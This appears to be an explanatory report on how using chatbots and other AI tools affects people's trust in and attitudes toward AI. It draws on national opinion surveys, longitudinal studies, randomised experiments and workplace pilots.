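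The experts who build and study AI have the most exposure to it, and they are much more optimistic about it than the public. In a comparison that Pew published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Familiarity may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The experts may also be right. Selection may contribute too, since people seldom make a career of a technology they expect to do harm, and those who come to fear it may leave. Many experts also earn their living from AI, which may influence their judgment.

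AI experts also disagree about AI, despite knowing it well. Pew Research Center reports that women are more negative about AI than men, both in the general public and among the AI experts it surveyed.

Researchers faced a similar problem with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s few Americans had heard much about it, but those who had tended to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment, published in 2009, that gave some participants balanced information about the risks and benefits. After reading it, people who valued individual enterprise and were comfortable with hierarchy became more favourable, while people with egalitarian and communal values became more wary. The information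 did not make people more favourable in general.

People who had already sought out information about nanotechnology were thus a poor guide to how everyone else would react to it. The same could be true of AI's early adopters. The comparison is imperfect because Kahan's participants read about nanotechnology, whereas chatbot users can see for themselves whether the product works. That experience may leave less room for users' values to colour their judgement of whether a chatbot gives good answers, but the question of whether AI will be good for society is more like the one Kahan asked.

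### More use, worse opinions

Public opinion of AI in the United States has mostly got worse as use has spread, whereas it should have improved if using AI strongly reassured people. Chatbot use has risen sharply since 2024, although part of the increase may come from a change in Pew's question, which in 2024 went only to people who had heard of chatbots and asked whether they had *ever* used one. By 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and many more people expected it to harm society than to benefit it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

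Yet Americans' opinion of AI improved and then worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest in a yearly series of surveys with Bentley University, found that the share who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Use of ChatGPT rose every year over the same period, from 18% of adults to 44%. Rising use alone can't explain both changes in opinion, so something else must have been affecting it.

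Americans have also become more impressed by AI's abilities without coming to like its effects more. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Their overall judgement of AI's harm and good barely changed. This resembles the Norwegian conscripts, who came to think immigrants were hard workers but not that immigrants made the country better.

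Changes in opinion have also differed by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* gives the percentage of Americans in each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% |

Chatbot use rose in all four age groups between 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, concern rose sharply among the youngest adults and slightly among those aged 30 to 49, fell among those aged 50 to 64, and did not change among the oldest. Someone who looked at only one age group could therefore conclude that using chatbots raises concern or lowers it, depending on the group.

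Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* puts daily use at 31% among adults under 30 and 34% among those aged 30 to 49, so young adults are not quite the heaviest users, though they are often described that way. Whether they are the most negative about AI, as is also often said, depends on the question. Adults under 30 are the most likely to predict that AI will harm society, but adults over 65 are the most likely to be more concerned than excited. The answers differ partly because older people more often say they are unsure what AI will do.

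New users alone probably can't account for the rise in concern among young adults. YPulse's *Even though Gen Z is most worried about AI, they've used chatbots* (2026), which summarises Pew's data, reports that chatbot use among adults under 30 rose 11 points, from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026. Concern rose by 16 points. Even if every additional user went from unconcerned to concerned, the other 5 points would have to come from people who had already used chatbots or still had not. This estimate is rough because the surveys took place in different months and some people stopped using chatbots while others started.

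Jobs are a likely source of the concern. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. A young person could pick up these beliefs from news of layoffs or from failing to find a first job. But using AI may also have contributed, since people who see a chatbot do a task well have more reason to worry about earning a living from that task.

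National trends therefore can't show how use affects an individual. Suppose that in one year 20 out of every 100 people take up chatbots, and the experience reassures 5 of them. In the same year, news about layoffs alarms 13 people who had been calm. The share who are worried rises by 8 points, even though using chatbots only reassured people. National worry could also fall when use only alarmed people, if good news reassured a larger group. The American trends rule out an effect strong enough to outweigh everything else, but use could still reassure people a little, alarm them a little or do neither.

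### Worried countries and hopeful ones

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup polled, taken together, but that people in Western countries were much more worried than people elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

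Positive feelings about AI were generally more common in countries where more people used it, which seems to support the idea that using AI reassures people. The United States did not fit this pattern, and Gallup called the wider puzzle the "Paradox of the Worried West". Canada is another example, because its share of daily users (29%) is not far below China's (35%), yet it ranks near the top for worry, while China has the highest share of people with positive feelings (90%).

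Wealth alone doesn't explain why some countries think better of AI than others. In the 47-country survey that Melbourne Business School summarises, 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. But Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and it had the highest share of daily users in Gallup's study (46%). There, 77% of people who had heard of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Something more specific than wealth must explain the difference between Singapore and Canada, such as trust in government, news coverage or the kinds of jobs people think are at risk.

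Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote the report, has suggested that a country's general mood also affects how people see AI. He told Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people who already live with a lot of stress may react to AI more negatively. This could explain the results from Egypt and Palestine, which are neither rich nor Western. It would be difficult to test with the survey, which can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

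Countries also differ in who answers the questions. Gallup's figures for AI's expected impact cover only people who had heard of AI, and in the typical country about a fifth of adults had not. Where awareness is low, the people who answer are probably more educated and more interested in technology than the rest of the population, which would make those countries look more optimistic than they are.

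Where people live may matter as much as whether they use AI. Among Canadians who had heard of AI, 64% were worried, so an American who uses AI every day is slightly more likely to be worried than a Canadian who has heard of it. Daily users in a worried country can worry less than others there and still worry more than most people elsewhere. Diego-Rosell told Gault that, within countries, frequent use is very strongly related to greater trust and lower worry, but "we do not know which direction that relationship ...".

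### Danes before and after ChatGPT

A study that follows the same people over time can measure how much of the gap existed before anyone used the product. In the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in Denmark asked people whether the benefits of using AI in health care outweighed the risks. In 2024 they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 people who answered both times, 1,195 had used it.

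| | Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,195 | 4,704 |
| In 2022, thought benefits outweighed risks | 62% | 35% |
| In 2022, were unsure | 19% | 43% |
| Of those unsure in 2022, saw net benefits in 2024 | 29% | 14% |

The second row measures selection directly. Before ChatGPT existed, people who would later use it were already 27 points more likely to see net benefits in medical AI than people who would not, so using it can't have caused that difference. The future users were also younger, better educated and more often male, which may explain part of their early optimism. The later gap would have looked like an effect of use to anyone who surveyed the two groups only in 2024.

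The last row is the best sign that use also changed some people's minds. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of ChatGPT users had come to see net benefits two years later, twice the share among non-users. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the sample to resemble the wider population. The odds of moving to "benefits" (the number of people who moved divided by the number who stayed unsure) were then 3.21 times as high among users as among non-users. Users were less than 3.21 times as likely to change their minds, because a ratio of odds overstates how much more likely an outcome is when that outcome is fairly common.

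Of the 226 future users who were unsure in 2022, 65 came to see net benefits. At the rate for non-users, about 31 would have. Even if ChatGPT caused the whole difference, it changed the minds of only about 34 people, or 3% of all the users in the study. Most users had formed an opinion before they tried ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that using it moved people from one settled opinion to another.

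ChatGPT may also have affected the gap by keeping users from losing confidence. Danes became more sceptical between 2022 and 2024. The share who saw net benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw net risks doubled to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more sceptical, but users less so. Among people who had seen net benefits in 2022, users had about a third the odds of becoming unsure that non-users had (odds ratio 0.32). Among people who had seen net risks, users also had lower odds of becoming unsure. So ChatGPT seems to have helped people hold or form a definite opinion, though not always a favourable one.

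A secondary analysis, which did not weight the sample, supports this reading. Among people who were unsure, ChatGPT users were more likely than non-users to move towards seeing net risks (odds ratio 2.35) as well as net benefits (2.92). The main, weighted analysis showed a clearer shift towards benefits. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because their sample was older than the Danish population and use may affect older and younger people differently. If the unweighted result is right, using AI helps undecided people make up their minds, more often in favour of AI than against it.

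The study's results may not apply widely. The average participant was in their sixties, and about half had diabetes, because the researchers drew the sample from an earlier study of that disease. Only 14% of the people invited to that earlier study agreed to further contact. Of the ChatGPT users, 13% used it often, so the results mostly describe people who had merely tried it. The question was also about medical AI, which is quite different from ChatGPT. If using ChatGPT did change opinions of medical AI, the effect would extend modestly beyond the chatbot itself, but this would be little evidence that use also changes worries about jobs or misinformation.

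The cause of the change is also uncertain. Because the study measured opinions only twice, it can't show whether people tried ChatGPT before or after they changed their minds. A retired teacher who read in 2023 that AI could detect tumours might have become hopeful first and then tried ChatGPT out of curiosity, but her survey answers would look the same as if using ChatGPT had changed her mind. Curious people may also have followed AI news more closely, used other AI tools or had friends who talked about AI, and the researchers measured none of these. More frequent surveys could establish the order of events, but to rule out the influence of curiosity, researchers have to decide at random who uses a chatbot, as several have now done.

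## How feelings about AI change from first use to months of use

Researchers tested the contact hypothesis on robots before chatbots. Robots suited these tests because few people had met one and experimenters could script what it did. The experiments measured feelings within minutes of a first meeting. Later studies of chatbots and office assistants have followed people for days, weeks and in one case a year, but most lack the randomly assigned comparison group of non-users that makes a short experiment convincing.

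### Five minutes with a robot

Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021), in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, recruited 40 pairs of people who knew each other, mostly friends and couples, at a university in the north of England. Only 3 of the 80 had ever interacted with a humanoid robot. Twenty participants spent up to five minutes in a pretend shop, where a robot called Pepper asked about their hair and recommended shampoo. Each then recorded a video about the meeting for the other person in their pair to watch. Psychologists call the viewer's experience extended contact, which means learning that someone close to you gets on with a member of another group. The remaining 40 people had no contact with a robot. Half recorded a video about a person they had recently met, and the other half watched these videos.

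Everyone answered a questionnaire about robots in general, scored from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative). Among people who had met Pepper, the average fell from 2.82 to 2.48, or about half a standard deviation, which is several times what Lowe found for contact between people. It hardly changed among the friends who watched their videos (2.75 to 2.74) or among those who recorded a video about a human (2.80 to 2.79). But the group that met Pepper had 20 people, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 points. They also answered right after a pleasant meeting in a robotics centre, where they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

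The researchers also used a reaction-time test, which measures how readily people pair pictures of robots with pleasant words. Scores improved both for people who had met Pepper and for the friends who had only watched a video. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since people who watched a video about a human also improved a little, though not significantly. The group that recorded those videos took the test only once, so any change in its scores could not be measured.

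In *My robot friend*, a pilot study of 28 students, Akay, Arslan and colleagues (2022) tested a more personal kind of meeting with a robot. They used a task that psychologists use to quickly build friendships between people from different groups, in which two people take turns revealing things about themselves. The 15 students who did this with a robot felt more positive emotions towards robots than the 13 who did not, and saw robots as warmer and more humanlike.

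Kanero and her colleagues later ran the procedure with 103 students and then with 148 members of the public. Members of the public who had talked with the robot trusted robots more than those who had only sat in the same room with it, and this trust was accompanied by more sympathy and better attitudes. Conversation itself therefore seems to increase trust, beyond any effect of getting used to the sight of a machine. But an experimenter in another room operated the robot, using answers the team had written in advance, so participants didn't encounter the misunderstandings and made-up answers that are common enough in chatbots to matter.

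### One conversation with a chatbot

In April 2023 many people had still never used a chatbot, so Schmidt and colleagues could compare a first conversation with none. In their preregistered experiment, some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. All 220 then answered questions about the chatbot, about AI in medicine, recruitment and government, and about what AI might do for society.

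The conversation made people fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more, but it also made them more critical of what it could do. Reassurance alone would not explain both changes, because people who were merely charmed should also have rated its abilities more highly. The researchers describe the new view as more realistic, which is plausible because GPT-3.5 made frequent mistakes. However, people who already expected little of the chatbot might have become less accurate by expecting even less.

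The change extended only partly to other kinds of AI. Fear fell for familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not for more abstract or speculative ones, and people's hope about what AI could do for society did not change. The Danish study of ChatGPT users, *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, also found a modest shift in opinions of medical AI. Its participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the two studies have different weaknesses, and their agreement makes it more likely that the effect on opinions of medical AI is real. The effect is also plausible, because using a chatbot gives people some idea of how a machine might answer a patient's questions.

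The results that showed no change are harder to interpret, because 220 people is a small sample for this purpose. If they formed two equal groups, the chance of detecting an effect depends on its size roughly as follows:

| True effect in standard deviations | Chance that 220 people would reveal it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 84% |

An experiment would need more than 3,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, which is about the average effect of contact between people. This experiment can therefore rule out a large rise in hope for society after one conversation, but not a small one. Suppose a chatbot reduced fear of itself by 0.4 and fear of AI in general by 0.2. That gap would be about as large as the one Lowe found for contact between people, and an experiment of this size would usually detect the first effect but miss the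 second.

The same problem affects the contrast between concrete and abstract uses. Suppose the conversation reduced fear of medical AI by 0.3 standard deviations and fear of a more speculative use by 0.2. The experiment could easily detect the first effect and miss the second, although they differ by only 0.1 standard deviations. Larger samples can detect smaller effects on general attitudes, and an experiment on work tasks with 1,041 British adults found that using generative AI made people more positive about the technology.

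The reassurance people get from using AI may not extend to fears about jobs. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a pilot in which 20 people used a chatbot in class. Their average score for the practical threat from AI fell from 4.17 to 3.73, about 0.3 standard deviations. Agreement that AI was causing people to lose work fell from 4.6 to 3.3, but agreement that AI would *not* replace workers stayed at 3.46. The two statements express nearly the same worry in opposite directions, so if people had stopped worrying, both answers should have changed. With so few people, the mismatch is probably due to the wording or to chance.

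The same class rated its chatbot highly for efficiency (4.6) and lowest for working with them on a common task (2.9). The students seem to have seen it as a quick and useful service, and if their attitudes improved, they did so without much of the cooperation that Allport recommended.

People who would rather avoid a chatbot might react differently from those who try one willingly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) distinguished these groups by asking participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of preference, to exchange text messages with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Both the AI and the human listeners were instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

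The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, but the conversation also shifted the preferences of people who had not. That weakens the idea that only willing users change their minds. It also means a change in preference is poor evidence that the experience was good.

### Five days of conversation

People's feelings about AI after a single conversation may not last, because the experience is new. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026) followed students at a university in Singapore who talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening, Monday to Friday. They spent another week writing a journal instead, and the order of the two weeks was random. After the ChatGPT week, they rated the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike than after the journal week, but their general attitudes to AI did not differ.

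This seems to repeat the pattern that Schmidt and colleagues found, in which feelings about the chatbot change but views of AI do not. However, the design could have hidden a real change. The researchers asked about attitudes only at the end of each week, and 27 of the 52 participants talked to ChatGPT in the first week. If that permanently improved their opinion of AI, both of their surveys would have included the improvement, leaving no difference between them. Only the 25 who began with the journal would have shown a difference, so the measured effect would have been about half the real one. In addition, 34 of the 86 people recruited missed the briefing, broke the rules or withdrew.

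*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Google DeepMind that tracked feelings from one day to the next. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the user's written answers to a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user.

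Whether the chatbot remembered people made little difference to how they felt about it. In all three groups, participants felt closer to it with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, which is about a third of the standard deviation between participants. Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's answers were did not change. The other increases are more believable as a result, because participants were not just rating everything higher as the week went on.

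Participants also became more accepting of people seeking advice from a chatbot (by 0.17 points), seeking friendship from one (0.47) and telling one intimate things (0.74). The questions were about chatbots and people in general, so the change went beyond the one chatbot they had used. It still concerned the kind of thing they had just spent a week doing, like the shift on medicine after a question-and-answer conversation. Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants in two of the three groups became *less* comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, so they had not warmed to every source of advice.

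Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, however, so the random assignment shows the effect of personalisation, not of use. Some of the increase might have come from answering the same questions five days in a row. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 did not finish the trial. The analysis excludes them, so the upward trend cannot have come from a change in who was in the sample. But people who were bored or annoyed by the chatbot had more reason to leave, and the trend might have been flatter with them included.

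### Weeks of work

People who use AI at work can find out whether its output is good when a program crashes or a colleague complains about a report. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students in San Diego using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students answered questions before and after an 80-minute lecture on the tool, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a large existing program.

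After the lecture, 49% said their trust had increased and 17% said it had decreased. After the project, 39% said it had increased since the project began and 37% said it had decreased. It would be easy to conclude that trust went up and came back down. The students' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show something different:

| Statement | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
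| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next because I understand it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

None of these averages fell during the project, and the rating that compared AI with a competent person rose significantly. But longer use divided students who had mostly agreed at first. Almost as many lost trust as gained it, so the average barely changed. Of the 35 students whose trust had grown after the lecture, 17 gained more during the project and 14 lost some.

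Less of the early gain may also have come from using Copilot than the label "immediate use" suggests. Students worked with Copilot for about 13 minutes of the lecture. For most of the remaining time, they listened to an explanation of how language models work and watched the instructor demonstrate the tool, including some of its mistakes. The largest change in the table was in how well students felt they understood Copilot, and good teaching may have caused it. Shah and colleagues had no similar class that went without the lecture or the tool, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

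In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed office workers at North Carolina's transport department before and at the end of an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The product drafts documents, summarises emails and takes notes inside office software. Of the 175 who took part, 124 gave usable answers both times.

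| Rating from 1 to 5 | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intention to use it | 3.80 | 3.88 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Only the fall in perceived usefulness, about 0.3 standard deviations, was statistically significant. The first survey asked how useful Copilot *would* be and the second asked how useful it had been, so the fall reflects unmet expectations more than a decline in usefulness. Employees still intended to use Copilot as much as before. Someone who expected it to transform her job but found that it only wrote decent meeting notes would answer this way.

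After eight weeks, fewer employees were concerned about accuracy and privacy, but more were concerned about jobs and skills. This is the clearest evidence in this research that using AI makes people less worried about the tool itself and more worried about its consequences. It also fits the national surveys in which many people trust AI's answers but still expect it to do harm. However, the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't rule out other causes, such as news about layoffs during those eight weeks.

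Shoghli and colleagues also sorted employees into Skeptics, Champions and a large group in between. By the end of the pilot, 40% of the 35 Skeptics had moved up to the middle group and 68% of the 19 Champions had moved down. This looks like calibration, as in the earlier example of the sceptic and the enthusiast.

Much of this change could have happened even if no one had used Copilot. People's survey answers vary from one occasion to the next. An engineer who fills in the first survey on the day his computer crashes may count as a Skeptic, then give his usual middling answers eight weeks later. When researchers single out the people with the most extreme scores, those people will on average score closer to the middle the next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

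The standard deviations in the table help distinguish the two explanations. If experience had drawn sceptics and enthusiasts together, opinions should have become less spread out. But the standard deviation for trust fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, and for usefulness it rose slightly. The three groups also ended the pilot at nearly their original sizes, so other people must have moved to the extremes to replace those who left. Some employees surely did learn from experience, but there is little sign in these figures that opinions converged across the workforce as a whole.

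People who did not complete the second survey had started out with much the same opinions as those who did, but the two groups' opinions may have diverged during the pilot. An employee who gave up on Copilot in the third week would have had little reason to fill in a survey about it in the eighth.

### A year after five weeks of assigned use

The longest of these studies followed up with people whom researchers had asked to use AI in the summer of 2024. In the original trial, 89 adults used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for example to talk through personal struggles or manage stress. Another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbot, found it more empathetic and were more satisfied with it, but did not report becoming more dependent on it.

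Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people a year later. The two groups did not differ significantly in positive attitudes to AI, negative attitudes to AI or dependence on it. Any change in feelings from the five weeks had either faded or become too small to detect. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.54 standard deviations, which is larger than almost any effect of contact.

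The groups may also have become alike because the comparison group began using AI more. Its members were free to use AI throughout, and over the following year chatbots improved and many people increased their use of them. The follow-up therefore tests whether an extra five weeks of use has a lasting effect, and is much weaker evidence about the effects of using AI every day for a year. People who answered the follow-up were also older and less impulsive than those who did not, and fewer of them had reported a mental health condition at the start (47% against 74%).

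People's reasons for using AI were more durable than any effect of the assignment, whose five weeks of instructions left no visible trace. At the end of the trial, Suh and colleagues asked participants how far they used AI for information, entertainment, company or escape, and their answers correlated at 0.75 with those they gave a year later. This favours selection as an explanation for at least some of the differences between heavy and light users, because motives this stable can continue to draw some people to chatbots and keep others away.

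### Whether the changes follow one curve

These results might seem to fit a single sequence, in which people warm to AI at first (the growing closeness over five days), become more critical when it makes mistakes (the disappointment in North Carolina) and finally get used to it (the lack of any difference after a year).

No study has observed such a curve. Detecting a rise followed by a fall requires measuring the same feeling in the same people at least three times, and the transport department's employees answered only twice, before the pilot and at its end. Akbulut and colleagues measured five times, but they fitted a straight line to the answers, which would not show whether the gains were slowing by Friday. Shah and colleagues measured trust three times, and the average never fell. Combining the studies into one curve means treating the San Diego students as if they were the North Carolina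 employees at an earlier stage, even though the two groups had different jobs, products and expectations.

The North Carolina results are also hard to fit to a single curve. Over the same eight weeks and with the same tool, trust stayed level, perceived usefulness fell, worry about accuracy eased and worry about jobs grew. How each feeling changed seems to depend on where it started and on what employees could learn about it by using the tool. They began with high hopes for Copilot's usefulness, which daily work could disappoint, but their trust was only lukewarm, which left less room for disappointment.

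The task probably matters too. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may never find out whether the advice was good, so pleasant conversations can keep raising her opinion of the chatbot. A programmer usually finds out quite soon if the code doesn't work. Consistent with this, closeness grew steadily in conversations about relationships, while programmers were divided in how much they trusted the AI. But the two studies also asked different questions, which could explain the difference instead.

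A workplace could settle much of this cheaply. The North Carolina department has about 11,000 employees and gave Copilot to 175 of them. It could have invited 350 volunteers, randomly chosen half to start first, and asked everyone the same questions every two weeks. The employees still waiting would have shown how much opinion changes without the tool, and the repeated surveys would have shown whether trust rises before it falls.

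## Which kinds of experience raise trust and which lower it

Almost as many of the San Diego students lost trust in Copilot during their project as gained it. Whether a person's trust rises or falls could depend on how much they know about AI, whether they are free to stop using the tool, how well it works and how its makers designed it. Randomised experiments show that visible errors lower trust and that flattery raises it. The evidence on knowledge of AI is mostly correlational, and so is the evidence on bad contact between human groups.

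### Bad experiences and the freedom to leave

Early research on contact between groups mostly studied friendly meetings, so it gave little idea of how much damage unpleasant ones do. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) compared the two across 238 samples with 152,985 people. People who had more good contact with another group were less prejudiced against it (a correlation of −0.23), but the link between bad contact and greater prejudice was stronger (0.37).

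Contact can still do more good than harm overall, because people usually report more good encounters than bad ones. It is also uncertain how much bad encounters cause prejudice, because about 85% of the samples were surveyed only once, and people who already dislike immigrants may remember an ordinary conversation with one as unpleasant.

Paolini and colleagues explain the imbalance with a 2005 model by the management scholar Jerker Denrell. People who enjoy a first meeting come back and can correct an impression that was too favourable, while people who have a bad first meeting stay away and never find out whether it was bad luck. Bad impressions therefore last longer, even if people give good and bad experiences equal weight.

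If this is right, the imbalance should be larger when people are free to leave. Paolini and colleagues used eight measures of that freedom, and the imbalance was larger with freedom on four, about the same on two and smaller on two. The table shows one measure that supports the model and one that does not. Higher numbers mean a stronger relationship with prejudice, in the expected direction.

| Participants' freedom | Good contact | Bad contact | Samples with bad contact |
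|---|---|---|---|
| Could decline to join the study | 0.26 | 0.42 | 68 |
| Could not decline | 0.20 | 0.11 | 7 |
| Could avoid the contact itself | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68 |
| Could not avoid it | 0.19 | 0.49 | 7 |

Denrell's model is about avoiding the contact itself, and the result on that measure was the opposite of what the model predicts. But neither result is firm, because for each freedom, only seven samples covered bad contact among people who lacked it. The imbalance between good and bad contact is much better established than this explanation for it.

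People can stop using a chatbot more easily than they can avoid a neighbour or a colleague, and their leaving changes what surveys of users find. Suppose 100 people with identical opinions try a chatbot. The first session goes well for 70 of them, whose trust rises to 60 out of 100, and badly for 30, whose trust falls to 40. Average trust is then 54. If 20 of the disappointed people quit, average trust is 57.5 among the 80 remaining users and 40 among those who left.

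Unlike in the earlier example of selection, the chatbot did change people's trust here. A survey of current users would include the 70 people it had reassured but only 10 of the 30 it had disappointed. Comparing users with people who have quit would also be misleading, because the 17.5-point gap between them came from luck in a single session with the same product.

Denrell's model also assumes that people who judge someone too favorably will discover their mistake if they keep interacting. People usually do notice a new colleague's faults, but a user who never checks a chatbot's answers may not notice that some are wrong, so too much trust could last as long as too little.

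### Mistakes that people see

The best-known experiments on machine errors are older than chatbots. In one task from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, while others saw their own results, both or neither. All participants then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's would determine their cash bonus.

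People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four experiments that tested this. In three of the four, this was true even of participants who had just seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Seeing human errors lowered confidence in human forecasts much less. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

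It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. Its predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so only about 18% were close enough to the truth to win a dollar. But switching to their own predictions was a mistake, because those would have earned only $1.38. Their trust in the model may have become more accurate while their choice of which predictions to use got worse.

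People who see generative AI make mistakes also become less willing to rely on it, but the effect can be quite mild. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers randomly set the number of failures at one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bidding procedure gave them no reason to bid less than they thought the chance was worth.

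| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Average reward if the tool did equally well for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Every bid is below the figure beside it, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and expected to do worse than the demonstration. But the tool's success rate fell by 44% between the first row and the last, while the bids fell by only 22%. By this rough measure, people reacted to the errors about half as strongly as they should have. Some may have bid a middling amount because they were unsure, which would also make the bids more alike. The experiment doesn't show whether people forgive AI less readily than they forgive each other, because no participant could choose a human instead.

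Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple might fail at anything. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, too close to show a real difference. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI showed some sign of the expected difference, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

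Outside the laboratory, reactions to errors vary. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days and tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how their trust had changed after a chatbot invented information. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and a great deal for 31%. One person had become a bit suspicious but added, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less." These recollections may be wrong, but they suggest that an error can lower trust without affecting use.

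People also don't have a strong general dislike of machine advice. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the aversion is changing fast, depends heavily on context and often results from how researchers study it. For example, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had to rely on either the model or the person for all their predictions, whereas most people who use a chatbot can accept one answer and ignore the next.

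### Choosing a tool, having to use it and being judged by it

An employee who has to use a chatbot can't stop using it after a bad first week. If Denrell is right, this should help her judge it accurately, because she will use it long enough to learn whether that week was typical. Employers can also take encouragement from Pettigrew and Tropp's finding that contact between groups reduced prejudice at least as much among people who had no choice about it. But in the samples that Paolini and colleagues collected, bad contact was most strongly associated with prejudice among people who could not avoid it. Compulsory use may therefore strengthen the effect that a tool's quality, good or bad, has on trust.

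The San Diego students used Copilot for a university course, so quitting was presumably harder for them than for someone trying it at home. That may partly explain why the results include so many students who lost trust. In the earlier experiment on emotional support, only people who had wanted an AI were better off with one, so colleagues who have to use a tool may not benefit from it as enthusiasts do.

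When a company requires employees to use an AI tool, usage also becomes an even poorer measure of trust, because the records will show everyone relying on the tool, including those who distrust it and rewrite every paragraph it produces.

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports this finding, from the same three researchers who had shown that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. So a company that lets staff edit an AI's drafts should meet less resistance than one that makes them accept them unchanged. But when the algorithm is more accurate than the person, the person's changes may well add errors.

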